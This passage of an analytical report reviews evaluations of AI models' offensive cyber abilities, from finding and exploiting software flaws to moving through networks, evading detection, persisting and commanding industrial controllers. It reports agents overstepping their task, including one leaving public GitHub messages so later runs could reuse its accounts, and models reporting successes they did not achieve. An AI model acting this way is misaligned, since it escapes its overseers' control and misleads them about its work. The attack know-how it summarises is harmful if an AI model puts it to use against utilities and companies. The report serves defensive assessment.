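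A more basic limitation is that these tasks are designed to be solvable. The model is guaranteed a weakness to find and a small target to search, while an attacker can't count on either.

### Real flaws in widely used software

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested Mythos Preview on real software partly because most of their existing tests had become too easy for it. Looking for undiscovered flaws also rules out the possibility that the model is recalling an answer from its training data. The researchers gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and another copy filtered the reports.

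The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a very heavily tested video library, but the researchers think it would be hard to exploit. A third flaw was in software that keeps customers' programs apart on shared cloud computers, and the model could not build a working exploit for it. None of these three prominent discoveries amounts to taking control of a machine. In other cases the model wrote full exploits, including one that gave an outsider complete control of a file server running the FreeBSD operating system.

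Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let other organisations search their own software with the model, and Anthropic itself scanned open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from the open-source scan by May. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6 per cent of the ones they checked were real vulnerabilities, but confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical.

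Outsiders have been more sceptical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public records after about five months. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He found that 245 findings had been withdrawn and only 202 fixed. Where both the model and the software's maintainers had rated a flaw, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Only one of the five reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a common data-transfer tool, was a vulnerability. Garrity still considers such models very valuable for finding flaws. His figures cast more doubt on the model's severity ratings than on its ability to find flaws.

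Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 projects by 2 November, and knew of patches for only 629. It says the number is low because people have to check each finding, report it and write a fix, and many maintainers are overloaded. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier finds the low number of patches odd, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

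He may be largely right on that last point. Carlini and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and publicly available model, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The evidence that Mythos Preview is different comes mainly from its success at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The researchers had left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so an attacker would still have needed a way through it.

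ExploitBench produced similar results. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the corresponding part of Chrome, and gives the model details of each repair. According to Cheng and colleagues, every model could trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 program on 21 of them. Only one other model did so, on two flaws and with a proprietary harness.

A second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws, with some defences switched off and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. An attacker could use any flaw that worked, but a tester who counts only flags cannot tell which problem the model solved. Cheng and colleagues also work at Anthropic. The company ran its own models in both tests, though the ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts.

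### From a published patch to an attack

Many attackers exploit flaws that have already been patched instead of looking for new ones. When a software maker publishes a patch, they compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then attack anyone who has not installed it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI speeds this up by giving models recent patches for Firefox and Windows, without source code for Windows. The table compares Mythos Preview's results on these patches with those from its search of about a thousand open-source projects, where it had no patch to guide it.

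| Test | Size | Crashes | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects (Carlini and colleagues) | About 7,000 entry points | About 600 | 10 |
| Firefox patches (Xiao and colleagues) | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Windows patches (Xiao and colleagues) | 21 | 18 | 8 |

When a patch showed where to look, the model turned about half of its crashes into exploits. Without a patch, fewer than one crash in fifty led to control of the program, although the model was run only once on each entry point. Counting crashes therefore greatly overstates how many exploits an attacker would have.

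The patch results are worrying because Mythos Preview worked so fast, producing its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues note that even Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices. Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, produced two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. The Windows exploits only give more rights to someone who already has an account on the machine, and the Firefox ones again leave out the sandbox, so an attacker would need other exploits as well.

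### A planted flaw and a real one

*The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, ranks 18 American and Chinese models on a "Cyber Weapon Index". Half of the score comes from an attempted intrusion and half from vulnerability research, in which the models looked for flaws in two compiled programs without the source code. One was a small program with a flaw that the testers had planted. The other was a large library in real use, with a subtle, genuine flaw that Booz Allen describes as previously unseen.

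Booz Allen reports that both American and Chinese models scored near the maximum on the planted flaw. On the real one, "every one of nine frontier API models scored zero". One model examined the right component and dismissed it as safe. But Booz Allen also writes that only Anthropic's leading models identified the flaw, and that only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If the nine included Anthropic's models, the zero must mean something other than failing to find the flaw. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* takes it to describe the scoring, not every attempt. The nine may also all have been other companies' models. Neither reading explains why eight of the 18 models scored zero for vulnerability research as a whole, when finding the planted flaw should have earned them something.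 Perhaps only some of the models did well at finding it.

The Next Web points out that Booz Allen sells cyber defences and launched a product against AI attackers alongside the index. That is a reason to be cautious about the company's more alarming forecasts, but less of a reason to doubt this result, which is reassuring about most models. The bigger weakness is that the result depends on a single real flaw.

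The zero result is compatible with the thousands of real flaws reported for Mythos Preview. That model may be an exception, but the tasks also differed. Anthropic counted any flaw the model found in more than a thousand projects, with the source code available. Booz Allen asked for one particular flaw in compiled code. An attacker who has picked a victim faces a task somewhere in between. The attacker can use any serious flaw, but it has to be in the victim's remote-login product, and the attacker may not have the source code.

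A larger test of real products followed within weeks. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, has a suite of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that OpenAI's newest model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several new vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system, and wrote a working exploit for that one. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the latest at the time, but Irregular does not say how many the exploit worked on. Even so, tests on current products come closer to the fourth achievement than most tests do. Booz Allen's index did not include OpenAI's model, so it is already out of date on which models can find real flaws.

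Irregular also gave both models short, well-defined tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85 per cent on these but solved only 15 per cent of the challenges on real products. The corresponding figures for Astra were 100 and 38 per cent. The two sets differ in more than realism, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much short tasks overstate a model's ability to exploit real products. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

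### Why controllers are different

Most of this evidence comes from browsers, operating systems and servers. In 2026 the security company Forescout tested Claude on an industrial controller. Forescout had written an exploit for a similar controller from the same manufacturer in earlier research, and wanted to know whether Claude could adapt it. Claude had the original exploit, a copy of the target controller's firmware (its built-in software) and the controller itself, but no source code and no debugger to show what was happening inside the device.

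Claude crashed the second controller, which Forescout says was not the difficult part. Getting the controller to run code the researchers chose took much longer. The model followed false leads and analysed unrelated parts of the firmware. The researchers switched to a stronger model, showed it where the flaw was and helped it interpret the firmware. The last stage of this work alone took eight and a half hours, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use. Once the exploit worked, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes, in which the controller sent a message over the network. The researchers then asked for a way to keep giving the controller commands. One attempt overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and disabled the device for good.

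Forescout accepts that the same researcher could probably have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. A beginner could not have given the model the help it needed. So in this experiment the model did not replace expertise, and it may not even have saved the expert any time. But the strongest model Forescout used was Opus 4.6, which had managed only two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. A model like Mythos Preview might need much less help. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* adds that $500 is nothing to a state-backed attacker. The expert's time probably matters more to such an attacker, but Forescout doesn't give a total for it.

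Closed firmware makes the attacker's work harder, but the Windows results suggest that a lack of source code is not much protection by itself. Xiao and colleagues did give their models other help, including the names of functions in the Windows code, a comparison of the old and new versions, and a virtual machine for testing each attempt. Forescout's model had less information. Closed firmware also hampers defenders. Outsiders can scan an open-source project and propose a repair, but a water utility usually has to wait for the manufacturer to find and fix a flaw in its controller. One flaw can also affect many products, and the one in Forescout's experiment is in a networking component that several products contain.

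Scarce hardware limits how many attempts a model can make at finding a flaw. Anthropic could run a thousand searches of OpenBSD because another copy of a program costs almost nothing and a crash does no lasting harm. With one controller on a bench, the model can make only one attempt at a time, and a bad attempt may damage the controller and end the project. Much of AI's ability to find flaws in ordinary software comes from making many attempts, which is much harder with one controller. An attacker who can afford several controllers is less limited. Defenders need the same equipment to test a patch before they install it, which is one reason they are slow to patch.

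A controller is in one respect an easier target than an office program, because crashing it may stop the pump it runs, whereas someone can just restart an office program. An attacker who only wants an outage might therefore be content with a crash and never need a reliable exploit. Forescout's accident, though a failure for a spy, may well have been enough for a saboteur. Even so, Forescout thinks attackers have easier ways to cause many kinds of damage, such as sending a controller ordinary commands.

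Slow patching helps attackers most. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, Firefox fixes reached users after a median of 19 days, and users then only have to restart the browser. Plants have to wait for planned outages to install fixes, and Xiao and colleagues point out that plants often run firmware that only the manufacturer can change. Known flaws may therefore stay open for years. In the December 2016 attack in Kyiv, the attackers were counting on such a delay when they tried to disable protective relays with a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed the year before.

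The speed of AI therefore matters less in OT than in an office. An attacker who has years to use a flaw gains little from having the exploit within an hour. Lower cost and less need for expertise matter more, since many old flaws in industrial devices have been safe to ignore only because exploiting them took too much work. Forescout advises plant owners not to leave a controller unpatched just because its flaws are hard to exploit. But old equipment varies, so an attacker still has to find out which model and firmware version a plant uses and adapt the exploit to it, as Forescout had to do for its second controller.

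Because plants patch slowly, they also benefit late, or not at all, when defenders use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory argues that essential functions should not depend on defenders finding and patching flaws before attackers use them. For more than a decade, the laboratory has promoted an alternative in which engineers identify the worst things that could happen at a plant and redesign it so that no computer command can cause them. At the invented water utility, that might mean fitting a dosing pump too small to add a dangerous amount of chemical, whatever flaws its controller has.

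## Moving through a network and staying in it

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one computer, which is seldom the one the attacker wants. The third link is moving from that computer to more useful ones and keeping access to them for weeks.

### What an intruder needs besides an exploit

The attacker first has to work out which other machines exist, what each one does and which of them can connect to each other. After that, most of the work is obtaining credentials and privileges. A credential is a password, a key or anything else that proves who a user is, and privileges are what the user's account is allowed to do. In many companies one central directory manages all the accounts, so an attacker who gains an administrator's rights over it can control nearly every office computer. Testers often make gaining these rights the goal of a simulated intrusion.

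The attacker may not need another exploit. One range in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* imitates a technology company's network. In just over four hours, Claude Opus 4.6 took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered there, without exploiting any software flaw. It used default and reused passwords and the administrators' own tools, much as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015. A second range, which models a healthcare provider and a government agency, took the same model about 48 hours over five sessions. The model's biggest advance came from cracking one administrator's password, which gave it access to six machines it had been unable to enter.

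Intruders also fail often, so an agent has to notice when a step has not worked, remember what it has already tried, and go back to a different route. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, until late 2025 many models lost track of where they were and recovered poorly from failures, so running them for longer mostly just cost more.

The attacker also has to avoid being noticed, since every scan and failed login can leave a trace. Most ranges don't score this.

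### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range, has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network. The agent must go from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The table also includes later results from AISI, its US counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

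| Model | Runs finished | Average steps reached, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | – | 28.5 |

Digital Watch had earlier reported that GPT-5.5 finished two runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to rank models of similar ability. A model with a 50% chance of finishing each run would finish three or fewer out of ten about one time in six, and six or more over a third of the time. On this evidence alone, the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be equally good. AISI has other reasons to think the newer version is stronger, including its success on a second range, Cooling Tower.

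The average number of steps is a steadier measure, but it can mislead too, because the steps mostly have to be done in order and one hard step can hold a model's score down. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says such a record cannot show whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. A human helper could make up for the missing skill with a single hint.

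An average of 28.5 steps leaves little room for improvement, so the range will soon stop distinguishing between the best models. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would become too easy, and that it would build some with monitoring and incident response. Its ranges still had no active defenders in July, and no post listed on its blog by late October announced results from a defended range.

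From the first results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. It would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended one. The test had no defenders, which makes it less realistic for a national grid operator than for a small utility. The intruders at the Massachusetts power and water utility stayed for about 300 days, which suggests that nobody was watching closely. Kimi K3's one finished run also matters for small utilities, because its maker, Moonshot AI, later released the model for anyone to download, and a criminal who targets such utilities can tolerate failing nine times out of ten.

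### Budgets and harnesses

AISI gave each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. In an earlier study with Irregular, AISI raised the limit on some of its narrow tasks from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The models needed the extra tokens to solve about 8 per cent of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the last. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

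The cost is low for a serious attacker. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also got less far. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success falls at first as the budget grows and more runs succeed, then rises once the extra money only prolongs runs that have already gone wrong.

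AISI has since found that fixed budgets can also understate what agents can do in other fields, including software engineering and mathematics. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the institute also says the estimated pace of progress depends partly on the budget a tester picks. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks.

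An agent that uses more tokens will usually also run more scans and try more passwords. In a monitored network, this gives defenders more chances to notice it, while in a range without defenders the only downside of a bigger token budget is the money spent. Scores at very high budgets are therefore a better guide to what could happen in an unmonitored network than in a monitored one.

The harness matters too, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Booz Allen writes that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Claude Mythos once it had an attack harness, but gives no figures. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* includes a more careful comparison on a practice network of 15 machines with 27 flags. Opus 4.6 found 14 flags when it worked alone, and 14 when it could start further agents to work in parallel. A team of agents that could message each other found 19, but the researchers disallowed five because the team had looked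 up published solutions, leaving 14. The older Opus 4.5 never found more than eight, although failures in the test infrastructure cut most of its runs short.

These findings may be compatible. Booz Allen seems to have compared a full harness with almost none, while the agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* all had the same tools and differed only in how they were organised. Giving a model tools and memory may help a great deal, while adding more agents may help much less.

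### Eighteen models on one network

The intrusion half of Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index uses a company-style network with a central directory. Each of the 18 models controlled one attacking computer and issued one command at a time, with almost no harness. Booz Allen scored seven stages: reconnaissance, first access, a stable foothold, stealing credentials, raising privileges, moving to other machines, and control of the whole directory. It repeated each test, starting the model with a stolen login in some runs and with nothing in others.

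The scores were based on network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors as well as the model's transcript. This is a strength because models sometimes report successes they did not achieve, as Claude did with passwords in the GTG-1002 campaign.

Claude Mythos, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2 reached the final stage. Four other models got as far as moving between machines, two as far as stealing credentials, one as far as establishing a foothold, and six only as far as getting in. The remaining model, Qwen3-Coder, did not get in.

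Booz Allen also says that only one of the 18 models can carry out the full attack, which seems to contradict the finding that four reached the final stage. Reliability probably explains the difference. With a stolen login, Claude Mythos took control of the directory in every attempt, and it was the only model to succeed from outside without one. The other three presumably succeeded only with the login, or only sometimes. The scores fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 never got beyond stealing credentials but scored 50 out of 100 for the intrusion, three points more than GLM-5.2, which reached the final stage at least once. A list of the furthest stage each model reached therefore makes the other models look closer to Claude Mythos than they are. Claude Mythos scored 86, and the next best model scored 56.

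Booz Allen calls the network "defended". It had sensors, but the company does not describe any person or software responding to what they detected. Without a response, the sensors can help score the attack but do not stop it.

### Three machines in a row

AISI's and Booz Allen's results come from very few networks, so a model could do well because one layout happens to suit it. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building ranges automatically. AI agents first attack real software with known flaws, one program at a time, and record what each flaw requires and what it gives the attacker. Other agents then link compatible flaws into a path across three parts of a network. The researchers keep a range only if an agent with full instructions can complete the path. The resulting test, RangeBench, has 287 different paths, each built in four network sizes, for a total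 of 1,148 ranges.

Each path has three hops, where a hop means taking over one machine and using it to reach the next. The first hop is the break-in from outside, which The Last Ones leaves out. Jiang and colleagues tested four models at three levels of information. At the lowest level, the model gets only an entry address and the objective. The middle level adds a map of the network. At the highest, the model also learns which services to attack, the known flaw in each, and any login it needs. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

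| Model | First machine, full information | All three, full information | All three, map only | All three, address only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 14.9 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 36.2 | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3 | 23.5 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Figures from Jiang and colleagues suggest that going deeper into a network is no harder than getting in. Kimi K3 took the first machine in 74 per cent of runs, the second in 87 per cent of those, and the third in 87 per cent of the runs that took the second. The other three models also did better on average at later machines than at the first. This is partly a selection effect, because the runs that fail at the first machine probably include many of the hardest ranges. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between 24.5 and 47 per cent of the runs that got into the first machine failed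 later, which they call a gap in sustained compromise. Even allowing for selection, most of that drop-off comes from having to succeed three times in a row.

Information made much more difference than depth. A map alone added only two to five percentage points, while full information more than doubled every model's success rate. The models apparently struggled most with finding each machine's weaknesses, since they did far better once they were told what these were. A real intruder rarely has a list of these weaknesses, so the figures in the last two columns are closer to an actual intrusion. Those figures may be too low for a patient attacker because every run ended after an hour.

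When networks had about 50 visible machines instead of seven, every model's success rate fell by roughly 10 points. Some runs by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have failed only because they ran out of time, since each model's median run in the larger networks lasted about as long as the limit allowed. Refusals also counted as failures, so a low score can reflect unwillingness as well as lack of skill. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to stop early.

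RangeBench is the best of these tests for comparing many paths, but every path is a chain of known software flaws. The attackers in Ukraine, at Colonial and in most of the Polish campaign moved through networks using passwords and legitimate connections. A model that does well on RangeBench could still miss a password shared by six machines.

### The same attacker with a defender present

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested the same attacking model, Opus 4.6, with and without an AI defender. The researchers are from Alias Robotics (which makes one of the defending models), a company that sells cyber ranges, and the University of Naples. They first used two small networks, with an hour for each run, and then the two larger ranges, with no time limit.

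| Range | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 flags | 4 with one machine guarded, 0 with all guarded |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with one machine guarded, 0 with all guarded |
| Technology company | 11 machines in 4 hours | 6 machines in 12 hours |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours | 0 machines in 7 hours |

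Guarding one machine achieved little, because the attacker could usually go through another with the same weakness. The defenders stopped the attacker completely when they guarded every machine, but on the 30-machine network they did this by blocking all connections to every server. No company could work like that, and a water utility that did it would cut itself off from its own systems. A fair test would also have to score whether ordinary users could still do their jobs.

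In the larger ranges, the defender also had a full description of the network, every administrator password and a 30-minute head start. It still lost control of the technology company's network. It changed the password of every account in the directory but left default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the changes. The attacker got into that system and read the new passwords. The defender did make the attack take three times as long, and a human team might have used the eight extra hours to step in.

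For the healthcare provider and government agency, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The comparison with the undefended run is uneven, because that attacker needed about 48 hours in all. The researchers stopped the defended run after seven hours because the attacker was making no progress. The defended result is still an improvement, since the attacker took no machines in those seven hours but had taken three in its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours.

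A rerun weakens the case that the defender kept the attacker from taking anything. The researchers replaced the defender with a smaller model, which put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still took nothing. According to the researchers, the main obstacles were the existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts. With only one run for each defender, it is unclear how much of the difference was luck.

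At the technology company, the smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But the smaller model then failed to change the important passwords and eventually locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender. Early detection is of little use to a utility that has nobody who can act on it.

### Being noticed

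Hardly anyone has measured how quietly an agent can work, as distinct from how far it gets. The best evidence comes from AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which tested several models on a copy of the institute's research platform with the same detection systems as the real one. Each agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step way to do this, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

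A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. AISI does not say what share of the activity the advanced system caught, or whether it would have caught the five-step attack in time to stop it. The result is most worrying for organisations that have only a basic system, as many small utilities probably do.

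In other tests the agents were very noisy. At the healthcare provider and government agency, the attacker set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. The defender at the technology company counted 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. A careful human intruder would avoid making this much noise, but agents that learned to solve puzzles with no penalty for noise have had little reason to avoid it. These counts do not show how quiet the agents could be if someone asked them to hide.

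Booz Allen told some models to be stealthy. OpenAI's general model refused, but a version adapted for security work complied. Booz Allen does not report how well that version hid, though it could have worked this out from its existing logs. Testers could count the alarms at each stage and record how much the agent had achieved before the first alarm that a competent analyst would investigate. They would also need ordinary users on the network, because almost anything an attacker does stands out on an otherwise idle range.

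### Staying for months

Persistence is the least tested part of the third link. Booz Allen has a stage for a stable foothold, but a model passes it by establishing one during the run, and nobody checks a month later whether it still works. The longest single session in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lasted about 22 hours, whereas Volt Typhoon has stayed in some networks for at least five years.

Some attackers don't need persistence. At the smaller Polish heating plant, the turbine stopped only 11 days after the first scans, and an attacker who finds a controller on the internet can finish within minutes. Persistence matters most to a state that wants to be able to cause an outage when it chooses, and to anyone who needs months to learn how a plant works.

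A test of persistence would have to measure at least three things, the first of which is whether the attacker's access survives a clean-up. Partway through, the testers would restart machines, change passwords, reinstall infected computers and close the original way in. They would then check which of the attacker's ways back still worked, and how long the attacker took to regain what it had lost. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest, since the attacker at the technology company recovered the changed passwords. The range's designers had also planted traces of an earlier intruder, including a backdoor (a hidden way back in). The smaller defending model removed the backdoor, but Opus 4.6, the stronger defender, did not. This is only weak evidence that a foothold can survive a clean-up by AI, because a person had planted the backdoor and it did not have to adapt.

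The second is detection over time. An intruder with a 1 per cent chance of being noticed each day would have only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 300 days. A 12-hour test would catch that intruder only about once in 200 runs, so a foothold that is almost certain to fail would look safe from detection. Testers would have to leave agents in place for weeks, on many networks, and record how many remained undetected at each point. They might speed this up by simulating the passage of time, but the simulated staff would have to log in, make mistakes and investigate oddities at a realistic rate.

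The third is the work of keeping access while waiting. Passwords expire, and companies replace machines and change their firewalls. An agent would have to keep accurate notes from one session to the next, check occasionally that its access still worked, and repair it when it didn't. Each check could expose it. This would probably take little computing, because no model has to run while a foothold is dormant. AI might reduce the human attention needed, if it let one operator look after hundreds of footholds that would otherwise need a team. None of the tests described here measures this, and human intruders already stay in networks for years without AI.

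One accident suggests how access might outlast a session. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times, with internet access, to compare an existing range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created. Later agents working on the same task found and used them, though nobody had asked the agents to cooperate. These were accounts on a public website, not footholds in a victim's network, but they let later agents build on an earlier run, whereas every run in an ordinary range starts from nothing. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July.

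## Reaching and commanding industrial control systems

Controlling an office network, even for weeks, does not let an intruder stop a pump. The intruder must first reach the control system, which is the fourth link in the chain. The fifth link begins once a controller accepts a command.

Sending a command can be easy because much industrial equipment doesn't verify who sent it. An attacker can also take over the supervisory platform, often called SCADA, the software operators use to monitor and command many controllers at once. But a controller may reject a command, and a local setting may prevent anyone from starting a machine remotely.

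Few published tests include reaching or commanding industrial control systems. A laboratory with real controllers costs far more than a copy of an office network and is easier to break, as Forescout found when Claude disabled one of its controllers. The main results come from AISI, Booz Allen, a US national laboratory and a security company called Frenos. They gave their models very different amounts of help, so their headline figures are not comparable.

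### A simulated plant

Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, has seven steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones. The conditions are otherwise similar. The agent again starts inside an undefended network and can use up to 100 million tokens. A run counts as finished only if the agent completes the whole attack.

Cooling Tower has fewer steps than The Last Ones, but the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, in April 2026, finished The Last Ones and not Cooling Tower. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the parts of Cooling Tower that imitate an office network.

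Testers could address this by starting some runs beyond the office network, with the access a successful intruder would have by then. They could then score the ability to get through the office network separately from the ability to attack the control systems.

In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs. No model had finished it before. With only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

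The score also doesn't show which steps were hard. A model would finish about three runs in ten if it had an 84 per cent chance of passing each of the seven steps, or if it always passed six of them and passed the other 30 per cent of the time. AISI charted the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones but not on Cooling Tower, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven unfinished runs ended in the office network or among the controllers. If they ended in the office network, the score may understate the model's ability on the industrial steps.

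The result shows that a model can get through the industrial part of a small simulated plant when nobody is trying to stop it. The best current models would probably do better than three in ten. AISI's post gives no Cooling Tower result for GPT-5.5, and stronger models have come out since. A larger token budget would probably help too, since AISI found that results on its ranges, as on its narrow tasks, improved steadily with more tokens and showed no sign of levelling off.

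The lack of defenders probably inflates models' results more on an industrial control range than on an office range, because an agent trying one thing after another would be easier to spot on a control network if anyone were watching. A simulated controller also does only what its designers thought of. It won't fail because someone scanned it, as real equipment sometimes does.

### Real equipment in a laboratory

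On 6 October 2026, Booz Allen published preliminary results from a hardware testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, that represented a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a testbed with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a supervisory platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that the equipment came from several manufacturers and that the network had separate office, intermediate and production zones.

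Booz Allen used two leading models, which it declined to name. Help Net Security writes that the operators gave the models only the boundaries of the subnets (sections of the network), while Infocom writes that they also gave general directions. Both say the models had no source code or engineering documents. The models needed a person's approval before using an exploit or doing anything with a physical effect.

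The models met all eight objectives, one for each scenario. In the fastest intrusion the accounts describe, a model was working in the control zone about 16 minutes after it broke through the perimeter.

The supervisory platform scenario is the most informative about the fourth link. A model first edited the wrong version of the operators' display and saw that nothing on the screens had changed. It then checked which sessions were live, found the version in use and took over the control room's screens. It also found that the platform's gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every controller the model had identified. The model could have sent commands to all of them through the gateway.

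The attack on the Mexican water utility did not show what a model would do once it got past the gateway's password. Booz Allen's models help answer that question, because they got inside a comparable system and made good use of it. The passwords probably explain part of the difference, since Help Net Security reports that the models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Most of the real attacks on water utilities and Polish energy sites needed little more than that.

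Some of the more alarming details are a model's claims about what it could do. One model wrote that it could send commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model inferred this ability and did not deceive an operator with false measurements. The difference matters because staff notice at once when something covers their screens, whereas plausible false readings can hide an attack for months, as they did at Natanz. In MITRE's terms, the model achieved denial of view but not manipulation of view, which would have required it to know what normal readings look like.

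Another model found a protective relay that kept trying to contact a communications partner and getting no reply. It flagged the relay as critical to safety and worked out how to impersonate the missing partner. Help Net Security says this could lead to control under the right conditions, so this is also a plan. A person without industrial training might not have recognised the relay.

In another scenario, a model found the robotic arm's programming interface and gained administrator rights. It mapped the arm's protective zones and limits of movement, then moved the arm, all within a few minutes. Moving the arm may not amount to disruption. The 16-minute run took place in a different scenario, so the two results do not show a single attack that runs from the break-in to a moving machine.

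Firewalls, separation between zones and security software on computers slowed the models, blocked some of their actions and flagged others. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got round such obstacles by changing method or route, but a model could not change a local-control setting over the network if it were a physical switch.

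Infocom also reports that the agents became harder to detect once they used the equipment's own protocols and connections that the network already trusted. Defenders therefore can't rely on agents being noisy as much as the office ranges suggest. Unlike thousands of password guesses, a stop command from the usual gateway looks routine unless someone asks why the operators would want to stop that machine.

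### What the approvals and the stopwatch leave open

An attacker could approve each step too, so the need for approval doesn't make the result irrelevant to real attacks. How to interpret the result depends on what the approvers did. If they agreed to everything, the models did nearly all the work, but if they rejected proposals that would have failed or broken something, the result partly reflects their expertise and makes the models look more reliable than they are. Counts of proposals and rejections, with the reasons, would show how much the approvers contributed. Because people approved each step, the test also cannot show how often an unsupervised agent would stop a plant by accident.

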